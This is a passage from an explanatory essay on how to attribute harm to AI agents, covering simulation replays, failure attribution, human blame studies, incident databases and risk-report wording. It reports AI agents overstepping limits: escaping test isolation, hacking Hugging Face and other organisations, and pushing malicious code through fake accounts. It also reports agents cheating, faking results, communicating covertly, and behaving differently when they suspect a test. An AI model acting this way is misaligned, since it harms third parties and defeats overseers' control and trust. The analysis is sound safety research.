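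Their tables of results do not give the size of the remainder, but it can be partly inferred from the rules of the simulations. In SocialNetwork, beliefs change only when agents post or react, so the remainder is the polarisation that the agents started with. In TwinMarket, if everybody holds, there are no orders, and prices presumably hardly move. Nearly all of the market's risk is then attributed to the traders, as much because "hold" was chosen as the safe action as because of anything the traders did.

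The clearest finding is that risk in the economy built up long before the extreme event. Nearly all of it had accumulated by somewhere between a fifth and just over half of the way through the run, depending on the model. In the market and the social network, the risk usually built up just before the event. An evaluator who examined only the last few steps before the economy's collapse would therefore have missed nearly all of the build-up.

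Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and close to 1 if a single agent contributes everything. The economy's averages of 0.46 to 0.61 support the claim, but the social network's averages of 0.33 to 0.40 do little to support it, since 20 scores drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero would give about 0.39. The claim that agents tend to raise or lower risk together holds up in the social network. The evidence from the market is less clear, because its figures of 0.25 to 0.35 are close to the 0.3 or so that ten unrelated agents would produce.

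The riskiest agents are usually also the most erratic. This is partly because of how risk and erratic behaviour are measured, since an agent whose scores are all near zero counts as both harmless and steady. The finding that a few types of behaviour account for most of the risk is more useful for prevention. In one market run, the agent that contributed most to the risk had instructions to trade for the short term, while a low-risk agent had instructions to invest for the long term.

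To test the scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the ten highest-scoring actions in each run with safe ones. Average risk fell by 51% to 78% in the market, 9% to 40% in the social network and 1% to 57% in the economy. The weakest result came from the economy run by Qwen-Plus, where replacing only the top three actions raised risk by 32%. Each score is an average over many combinations, so removing a high-scoring action from the actual run may not reduce the risk.

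The Shapley scores beat every rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. The strongest rival was the simplest replay, which replaces one action at a time and records the fall in risk. It did better than the Shapley scores in several of the social network tests, and it needs a few hundred simulations per run, while the Shapley method needs several hundred thousand.

Evaluators can't safely reduce computation by scoring only the most prominent agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) found that attributions from small panels of highly visible agents disagree with those from the full system.

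### When the other agents react

Tang and colleagues' replays repeat every action they don't replace, even if the agent would no longer choose it. Suppose one trader sells, and a second panics and sells as a result. If the replay changes the first sale to a hold, the second trader still panics and sells. The method therefore attributes the panic to the second trader alone. Similarly, counting only chosen escalations in Payne's war games assigned responsibility to the rival for reacting to an accident. The replays need no new calls to a language model, so it is feasible to run hundreds of thousands of them.

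Letting the other agents react can change the verdict completely. In the two-utilities example, suppose B took its risky action only because A had. If A acts safely, B does too, and the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A's action then accounts for the full 0.7 difference, including the part that came through its effect on B.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split an effect like this into the part that passes through agents' later actions and the part that passes through the environment. For A and B, it works as follows:

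1. Leave A's risky action in place, but have B act as it would have if A had been safe. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so 0.5 passes through B.
2. Now make A's action safe as well. The risk falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so 0.2 passes through the grid itself.

The order is important. If the evaluator measured the grid's part by making A safe while B stayed risky, the risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and the two parts would again add up to 1.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the parts in their version always add up to the total effect.

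In the main example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The treatment failed after the clinician accepted a recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The change in the patient's condition accounts for 54.4% of that effect, and what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards accounts for the other 45.6%.

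Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. The clinician could be expected to foresee how the drug would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond to the change. Leaving out the part that passes through the AI would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure depends on judging the AI's responses to be unforeseeable.

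Their method infers which random draws could have produced the observed run and averages over 100 samples of them, rather than rerunning the simulation with the original draws. This requires an assumption about how chance enters the process, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. The assumption is needed because different models can fit all the observed data and still give different answers about what would have happened, as World A and World B do. An evaluator who has saved the random draws does not need the assumption for the weather, but may still need it for the choices of a hosted language model.

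### Rerunning fatal car crashes

Replay is most developed in research on automated driving. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, obtained records of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results. Waymo's researchers then replayed 72 of them with the company's automated driver in place of one of the people involved.

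In the first study, from 2021, the automated driver avoided every crash when it replaced the person whose unexpected move started the conflict. When it replaced the person who had to respond, it avoided 82% of crashes.

These figures use the original drivers as the baseline, and the police had reported many of them as impaired. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) added a harder comparison in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They modeled a human driver who is sober and always watching the road, which they point out no real person is, and based the model on how quickly and how hard real people brake and swerve. They then compared this model with the automated system in the 16 conflicts that still called for emergency braking or steering.

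| Driver | Crashes prevented, out of 16 | Reduction in risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's automated driver | 12 (75%) | 93% |
| Attentive human model | 10 (62.5%) | 84% |

Replacing the original driver with Waymo's prevents 12 crashes, but a sober and attentive human would have prevented 10. That difference of two is too small to rule out chance, although Waymo's driver also reduced the severity of crashes that neither could avoid. The human model started each conflict at the same speed and position as Waymo's driver, so the comparison covers only the last-second response and leaves out any advantage from driving more cautiously beforehand.

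Scanlon and colleagues also faced a problem like that of the speeding streetcar and the falling tree. The automated driver keeps to the speed limit, so it would often have reached the junction at a different moment from the original driver and missed the other car by luck. They adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles still met. The study therefore estimates how Waymo's driver would have handled the encounter, which is more useful for predicting safety than knowing whether the crash would have happened with that driver on the road that day.

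The selection of cases also limits the conclusion, because every case began as a fatal crash with people driving. The sample can show how many of those crashes the automated driver would have prevented, but not how many crashes it would have caused on trips that people completed safely. Similarly, evaluators who replayed only the storms that the controller lost would learn how often the agent did better, but nothing about the storms in which it did worse.

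Waymo also replays events in which a person stepped in. Over 6.1 million miles of automated driving in 2019, it counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. In the simulated cases, a safety driver had taken control, and the simulation predicted contact if the driver had not. Evaluators could likewise replay a run without the intervention whenever a human reviewer stops an agent partway through a harmful action, since those runs would count as safe if only actual harms were recorded.

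### Asking a language model to name the step

Replays are expensive, so many developers instead give the transcript to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. The goal is usually to find the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it. Step accuracy is how often the model names that step, and agent accuracy is how often it names the agent that took it. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

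The first large test used expert-labelled failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing. A later method based on causal inference identified the right step 36.2% of the time. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that general reasoning models mostly scored below 10%, and that a small model trained on the results of counterfactual replays beat much larger ones by up to 18 points.

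Those figures come mostly from 2025 models, and part of the low score reflects disagreement over the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 96% of the time on one set of failed retail tasks. This rule beat GPT-4o on every set the researchers tried. On a set of airline tasks, Mistral-Small-24B scored 41% against the rule's 88%. Its score rose to 85% after the researchers told it that when an agent fails to do something, the decisive step is the one where it gives up. The model had interpreted the runs fairly well but had picked earlier causes than the labeled ones.

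One way to avoid disputed labels is to create failures with a known cause. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the opening of successful runs exactly and then inserted a single error, which gave them 12,326 failed runs. Each label is based on how the run was made, but an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

Canale and Soulis don't use labels, because they replay each run to test whether the proposed correction works. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to always choose the last step, its corrections raised the success rate by only 28.1 points over the placebo, compared with 45.2 when it could choose any step. All 13 models they tested, most of them released in 2026, achieved gains of at least 32 points, so current models are much better at diagnosis than the 14% suggests. But even choosing the best of all the models' corrections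 for each run would have led to success only 72.3% of the time, and 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

The answers are also unstable. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 failures a second time, it gave the same step for 74% of them. An evaluator who asks once for the cause of a blackout may therefore get a different one by asking again. It is safer to have the model suggest a few candidate steps and then replay each one, with a placebo.

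## How people and incident records assign cause

When evaluators can't replay a run, someone has to read the transcript and decide what caused the harm. Jurors, journalists and compilers of incident databases make the same judgement from much shorter accounts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people make this judgement when an AI is one of the possible causes.

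### The bank hack

Participants from the UK and the US read a story in which an AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. This is the but-for test expressed as a probability, so a low rating means that participants saw that contribution as necessary for the losses.

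The first experiment had 50 participants. In its scenario, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses. They put the likelihood of the losses at 16 without the AI and 38 without Brown.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied the AI's agency, meaning how much it decided for itself. In the low-agency version, Brown told the AI to break into the bank. The medium-agency version repeated the first story. In the high-agency version, Brown only mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign. The AI then decided that money would increase its own influence, and hacked the bank to get it.

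| Average rating (AI / Brown) | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the losses | 62 / 82 | 80 / 51 | 78 / 48 |
| Deserved blame | 47 / 87 | 74 / 50 | 73 / 49 |
| Could have foreseen them | 52 / 81 | 69 / 42 | 69 / 41 |
| Likelihood of losses without it or him | 22 / 24 | 19 / 41 | 29 / 48 |

The AI's causal rating rose by 17 points when the AI chose the crime, but no further when it also chose the goal. Participants seem to have cared about who decided to break the law. In the first experiment, 26% of their written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm. This fits philosophical accounts in which norms are part of causation.

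### Swapping the roles and adding suspects

The third experiment swapped the roles, so an AI gave Brown the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Together, the second and third experiments show how people rate the same conduct by a human and by an AI.

| Conduct | Causal rating if a human did it | Causal rating if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 82 | 56 |
| Carried out the order | 84 | 62 |
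| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Decided to hack, and did it | 93 | 80 |

The human gets the higher rating in every row. The two experiments recruited participants separately, with average ages of 38 and 45, so people were not randomly assigned to judge the human or the AI. The age difference seems unlikely to explain gaps of 13 to 26 points, though. If transcript graders share this tendency, a human baseline will mislead them, because they will see a human operator as more of a cause than an agent that flipped the same switch.

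The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the low-agency story, the developer had found that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave the developer 78 for causing the losses and the AI 54, although the AI did the hacking. Brown's rating was slightly above the developer's, but the difference was not significant. In the medium-agency story, the developer had skipped the safety tests, and its rating was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Adding the developer barely changed how people rated the AI, but it lowered Brown's rating, especially in the medium-agency story. (That story also had Brown leave the AI unsupervised, which ought to have raised it.)

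In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out.

| Causal rating | Low agency | Medium agency |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 89 | 25 |
| Language model | 52 | 69 |
| Agentic tool | 57 | 78 |

With medium agency, Brown's score was 25, about half the 51 he got when the story described the AI as one system. He made the same vague request in both versions.

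### Where causal and counterfactual ratings separate

When Brown orders the hack, participants rate him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, but they think the losses would have been about equally unlikely if either one had been absent. The same thing happens when the AI gives the order and when the AI is split in two. People apparently see that the order and its execution were both necessary, but probably also use the word "cause" to express who was in control and who is to blame.

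With the split, Brown's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, and the estimated likelihood of the losses without him fell from 41 to 31. People therefore thought him more necessary but, oddly, less of a cause. Carro and Lagnado correctly report a drop on every measure, but a lower counterfactual rating means that his contribution mattered more. They suggest that people assign each agent less responsibility when several agents overdetermine an outcome. That may be how people reason, but the hack was not overdetermined. Brown, the language model and the tool formed a chain, and the story mentioned no backup for any of them.

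A grader who answers "how much did the agent cause the blackout?" is probably reporting both how necessary the agent was to the harm and how much it was to blame. An agent that followed a reckless instruction will tend to score lower than one that took the same action on its own initiative, even if the grader thinks both were equally necessary. The score may also depend on whether the log lists one agent or a planner and three tools. It would be better to ask graders separately what the agent did, whether it was allowed to do it, and whether the harm would have happened without it. It would also be better to settle the list of possible causes before anyone reads a transcript.

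Even the counterfactual ratings were only opinions, because the stories gave no information about what the AI would have done if Brown had never logged on. The experiments therefore can't show whether people's counterfactual judgements are accurate. With a simulated grid, evaluators could test this by checking graders' answers against replays. The experiments also tested only members of the public, on one crime at one bank, and trained graders with a full log might do better.

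### What an incident database counts

The OECD's monitor sorts news reports about AI into incidents and hazards. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if the development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to harm. The EU's AI Act also uses "directly or indirectly" to define the serious incidents that providers of high-risk systems must report.

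Neither definition mentions a baseline. If the grid agent ran a real grid, each of its 30 blackouts could qualify, including any that would also have happened under the standard controller. A broad definition is reasonable for a database, because nobody can prove causation on the day of the event and a strict rule would exclude most of the cases worth studying. But a count of these incidents doesn't account for the background rate.

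The monitor's entry on Emergence World, the simulated town where all ten Grok agents died, has a headline claiming that Grok "causes total societal collapse in simulation", despite the creators' disclaimer about causal claims. An AI-generated explanation counts the collapse as harm to communities, "even if virtual", and the entry is labelled as an AI incident with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm.

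No person died, and the entry's reasoning has other problems. To support the label, it cites real-world misuse of Grok involving hate speech and sexual images, which is unrelated to the town. It also credits Gemini with maintaining order, even though that town had 683 crimes. The OECD states that these entries are not its official views, but anyone who downloads the labels and counts the deaths will not see that disclaimer.

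The monitor has rated real break-ins less severely. In August 2026, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* summarised how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside companies. The monitor labelled this only a "hazard", on the grounds that the article described "no realized harm". The article was mainly about the need for regulation, and the monitor's AI seems to have classified the article instead of the event.

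A later entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), labels some of the same break-ins as an incident. According to its explanation, a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)" of the models directly caused the harm. People had misconfigured the environments, so this wording describes a human error as a fault in the AI.

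METR instead records how agents behaved. It has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and by what it did to avoid detection. A transcript can support both judgments without any claim about what would have happened otherwise. But judging what an agent did knowingly requires its written reasoning, which public databases usually lack because developers report voluntarily and leave out sensitive material.

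### How OpenAI explained the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames both the models and the company. The models cheated, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI ran the tests without safeguards that its public products have, and its staff failed to escalate early warnings.

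OpenAI supports parts of this with data. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they had set up, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The association is strong, but nobody chose at random which tasks would go unsolved, and discussing a task on the board is very different from attacking Hugging Face.

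The evidence about the safeguards is better because OpenAI ran a comparison. It built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A fall that large would mean that the public set-up prevents at least 99% of the compromises in the test.

The model and the missing safeguards were each a full cause of the intrusion. The set-up could only matter because OpenAI had a model that was able and inclined to do this, and OpenAI's own analysis found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. The set-up also did not determine what every agent would do, since some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join in.

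OpenAI also claims, based on applying its current system for monitoring models' reasoning to the incident records, that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, which is like letting an evaluator replay storm 57 knowing where the lightning will strike. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, and the activity continued.

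OpenAI's two accounts differ on those warnings. According to the technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post uses "should have" instead. With that wording, the company accepts that it failed to do what it ought to have done, not just that an earlier response was possible.

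The period under investigation also affects which causes an investigator can find. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The training runs and the missed warnings came earlier, so they are part of the background to that week. The analysis can therefore explain how the agents came to cooperate, but not why OpenAI had agents like these.

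### Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute

In the UK institute's incident, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from the incident.

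AISI lists the agents' persistence, the faulty prompts and the lack of live monitoring as causes. It also points out that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because models with safety training had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI does not weight these causes, which is sensible because any of them might have been necessary for the incident to happen.

The counts allow a rough comparison between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven between Mythos and Sol about one time in 50 if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so several of the nine runs may have a common origin. The model probably made a difference,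 but these figures can't show how large it was.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If awareness was the cause, the improvement may disappear in real use, as with the models that stopped blackmailing when they suspected a test.

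### Anthropic's changing account

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged what happened to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

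The second version is better, and the first already contained the evidence for it. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came to recognise that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. All six runs shared the faulty set-up, so it helps explain why Claude reached real companies, but it can't explain why one model stopped and another did not. Anthropic rightly warns that this was not a controlled comparison, because each model faced a different scenario.

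Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the original search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A search this wide helps to establish how rare the behaviour is, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real system, which must be far smaller.

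| Incident | Causes in the model, according to the organisation | Causes in the set-up and among the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication, adopting other agents' goals | Safeguards left off, flaws in the isolation, early warnings not escalated |
| Mythos 5 and Sol (AISI) | Persistence, with deception as a by-product | Open internet, faulty prompts, no live monitoring, no explicit ban |
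| Claude tests (Anthropic) | Motivated reasoning, willingness to do harm for a narrow task | Accidental internet access, a false statement in the prompt, no live monitoring |

All three organisations were investigating themselves, and each had reasons to prefer some causes over others. A developer may find it easier to admit to a faulty configuration, which it can fix in a week, than to a faulty model. Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate this claim while it withholds the logs. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, investigators could replay the runs with the safeguards on.

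### The dispute over "going rogue"

News reports and politicians often describe these events as AI going rogue. Rep. Lieu's office used the phrase for the OpenAI models in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), and added that the same acts by a human would be a felony. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude "broke out" of its test environment, although Anthropic says Claude went through an open connection and never deliberately tried to escape.

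Two descriptions of the same 122 runs in the AISI incident show how much word choice can change the apparent cause. The subheading of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes the models as going rogue and attributes this description to the institute, whose public account doesn't use the phrase. Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

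Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He objects mainly that the phrase "go rogue" makes AI agents sound beyond their makers' control, which implies that the companies could have done little about it. He says that software with a fixed goal and no stated limits will try every route to that goal, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. He names the problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer plays a game that could start a real nuclear war.

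This describes the Anthropic incidents fairly well. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for its target and wrongly stated that nothing was real. A human tester whose client had said the same would have a good defence against a felony charge, at least for what they did before noticing the mistake.

The explanation that nobody specified the limits fits the Hugging Face intrusion less well, because OpenAI had set some. It had cut the agents off from the internet and meant them to work separately, and they got around both restrictions. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope", then continued. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the same pattern in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, where a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. The explanation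 is inadequate when a limit exists and the model notices it but carries on.

"Going rogue" implies both that the OpenAI agents knowingly exceeded their limits and that the company couldn't have prevented it. The evidence supports only the first claim. Ordinary safeguards sharply reduced similar behaviour in OpenAI's later test, so the company could very probably have prevented it. Desai is right to reject the suggestion that the companies were helpless, but this doesn't require denying that the models behaved badly.

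Carro and Lagnado's developer experiment suggests that the public can see both an AI and its developer as causes of the same harm. Participants who read about the developer's negligence treated the developer as a major cause but still held the AI responsible. They could do so because the story included the negligence, which headlines about rogue AI usually leave out.

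## How developers' risk reports and laws count an AI's contribution

Companies that report on catastrophic risk, and legislatures that regulate it, have to decide before any incident how much an AI must contribute to a harm for that harm to count. They usually set this threshold in a short phrase, and the phrases differ most in how they treat harm that was likely to happen anyway.

### The words that decide what counts

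Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model poses a significant risk of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The catastrophe may come long after the action. For example, a model could alter the results of safety research, which could later allow a more dangerous model to pass testing.

Suppose Claude falsifies a safety test, and managers who trust the result release a system that causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that they would have released it even after a bad result, because they were worried about a competitor. Claude's action then fails the but-for test. It still contributed to the release because the managers relied on the false result, much as each of two merging fires contributes to burning down a house.

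In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) agrees with Anthropic's rating but words the claim differently, referring to catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled" by the model's misaligned actions. To enable something usually means to make it possible, and the false test result didn't make the release possible, because the release was coming anyway. On a strict reading, METR therefore agreed to a narrower claim than Anthropic made. METR probably didn't intend the difference, since its review also quotes Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's own wording varies too. The summary in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses "substantially contribute", while the passage METR quotes from the same report uses "contribute significantly".

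Anthropic also leaves out threats in which intentional harm by humans plays "a central role". If a model plants a weakness in software and a criminal exploits it a year later, someone has to decide whether the criminal's role was central. Hart and Honoré would say the criminal's free choice broke the causal chain, but an evaluator worried about sabotage would surely want to count the case.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 has the strictest wording. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level, meaning that it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario. A model does not meet this test if a textbook or a rival's model could provide the same help, so if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would meet it. Meta's lower "high" level covers models that give significant uplift. Meta would not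 release those without further safeguards, so the strict wording mainly affects the decision to stop development.

California's law, SB 53, covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A material contribution need not be a but-for cause, as in the British case of the steel worker with lung disease. But SB 53 excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model).

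Under that exclusion, a developer can defend itself by pointing to a textbook or website that has the same information, but not by pointing to a competitor's model. The exclusion covers only information. If a model spends a week helping an attacker find out why an experiment keeps failing, a textbook on the same subject may not be a substantially similar source.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct also had to be a "substantial factor" in it, an old legal test that juries apply mostly by intuition. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law.

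The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes weapons risk in terms of a change, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Whether a model lowers a barrier depends on how high the barrier was before, and so again on whether the starting point includes other AI models.

| Wording | Does it include a harm that was likely anyway? |
|---|---|
| "Contribute significantly" (Anthropic) | Probably, if the AI played a large part |
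| "Substantially enabled" (METR) | Less clearly, since the phrase suggests that the harm needed the AI |
| "Uniquely enable" (Meta, 2025) | No, if other tools would have been enough |
| "Materially contribute" (SB 53) | Yes, unless the AI only gave information available without foundation models |
| "Caused or materially enabled" (RAISE Act, as first passed) | Possibly, through "substantial factor" where a person did the harm |
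| "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" (EU Code) | Only if the AI made the harm much easier |

These readings matter only if regulators and courts adopt them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California implements its law will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

Companies also do not always use legal terms in their legal sense in their reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with SB 53 in separate documents. A rating of very low risk in the report is therefore not an estimate of how likely Anthropic's models are to contribute to an incident that kills 60 people.

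### Marginal and absolute risk at Anthropic

The February report promises to assess both the marginal and the absolute risk of each threat. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems pose "over and above" the risks from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Absolute risk normally means the total risk, with no baseline subtracted. Under Anthropic's second definition, it means the total risk there would be if everyone in the industry behaved as Anthropic does, which can be higher or lower than the real total.

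Suppose the most careful of five developers adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the other four add 1 point each.

| Measure | Careful developer | Any of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Risk if all five behaved like this one | 1 point | 5 points |
| Total risk from the real industry | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |

The careful developer could truthfully report an absolute risk of 1 point, in Anthropic's sense, even though the world faces a risk of 4.2 points. The 1-point figure is a sensible basis for judging the developer, because it doesn't blame the company for its competitors' carelessness or let it use their carelessness as an excuse. But it is a poor guide for a government that wants to know how much risk the world faces.

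The figures in the table are additive, but real risks may not be. Five models might each be able to supply the one step an attacker is missing. If any single developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each developer's marginal risk is zero, although the five together created the whole danger. The but-for test fails here for the same reason it fails with two merging fires. Anthropic's absolute measure works much better, because an industry in which every developer offers that step is clearly dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, approves of covering both measures.

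The February report also argues that the benefits of Anthropic's work outweigh its downsides, because staying in business at the frontier lets the company do beneficial things, such as making safety practices practical for others. This argument compares the actual world with one in which Anthropic is not at the frontier. No trial can test that comparison, and it depends heavily on what one thinks the remaining companies would do.

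### Is a 50% rise very large?

Anthropic says it prioritizes the kinds of sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in the chance of one of its worst-case threats. A footnote gives the example of a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe.

A 50% rise is a relative risk of 1.5, the same as the grid agent's, so a court that required a doubling of risk would not count it.

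Anthropic's lower threshold is still the better one for its purpose. A court applying the doubling rule is deciding whether someone must pay for an injury that has already happened, whereas a company choosing which threats to work on is trying to prevent one. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people has a 1% chance of happening, and sabotage raises that to 1.5%. The extra half a percentage point amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, which the company should not ignore just because the risk did not double.

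According to a second footnote, if AI raises the likelihood of a catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from the rise is about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. This is correct, but the phrase "nearly as big" in the main text somewhat overstates the potential impact.

A 50% rise from one in a million meets a proportional threshold just as a 50% rise from 10% does, though it is much less worrying. The threshold, like the doubling rule, also becomes impossible to reach when background risk is high, since even a rise from 70% to certainty is only a 43% increase. Few people think the background risk of global catastrophe is nearly that high, but the rule would fail in a scenario evaluation built around a crisis that is already going badly. An evaluator who borrows the figure should therefore set a threshold in percentage points as well.

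### Ten small steps

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk is about which baseline to use. The main candidates for developers are a world before modern AI, their own previous model, and a competitor's model.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year before modern AI. A developer then releases one model a year for ten years. Each model raises the yearly chance by 10% compared with the model before it, which is the most the developer's rule allows for a single release.

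| Release | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Rise over previous model | Rise over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

All ten releases pass, but by the fifth the total rise has exceeded the 50% that Anthropic calls very large, and by the eighth the risk has more than doubled. Over the decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 16%, compared with about 10% if the risk had stayed at its starting level. A developer that kept the pre-AI baseline would have seen this increase in its own figures.

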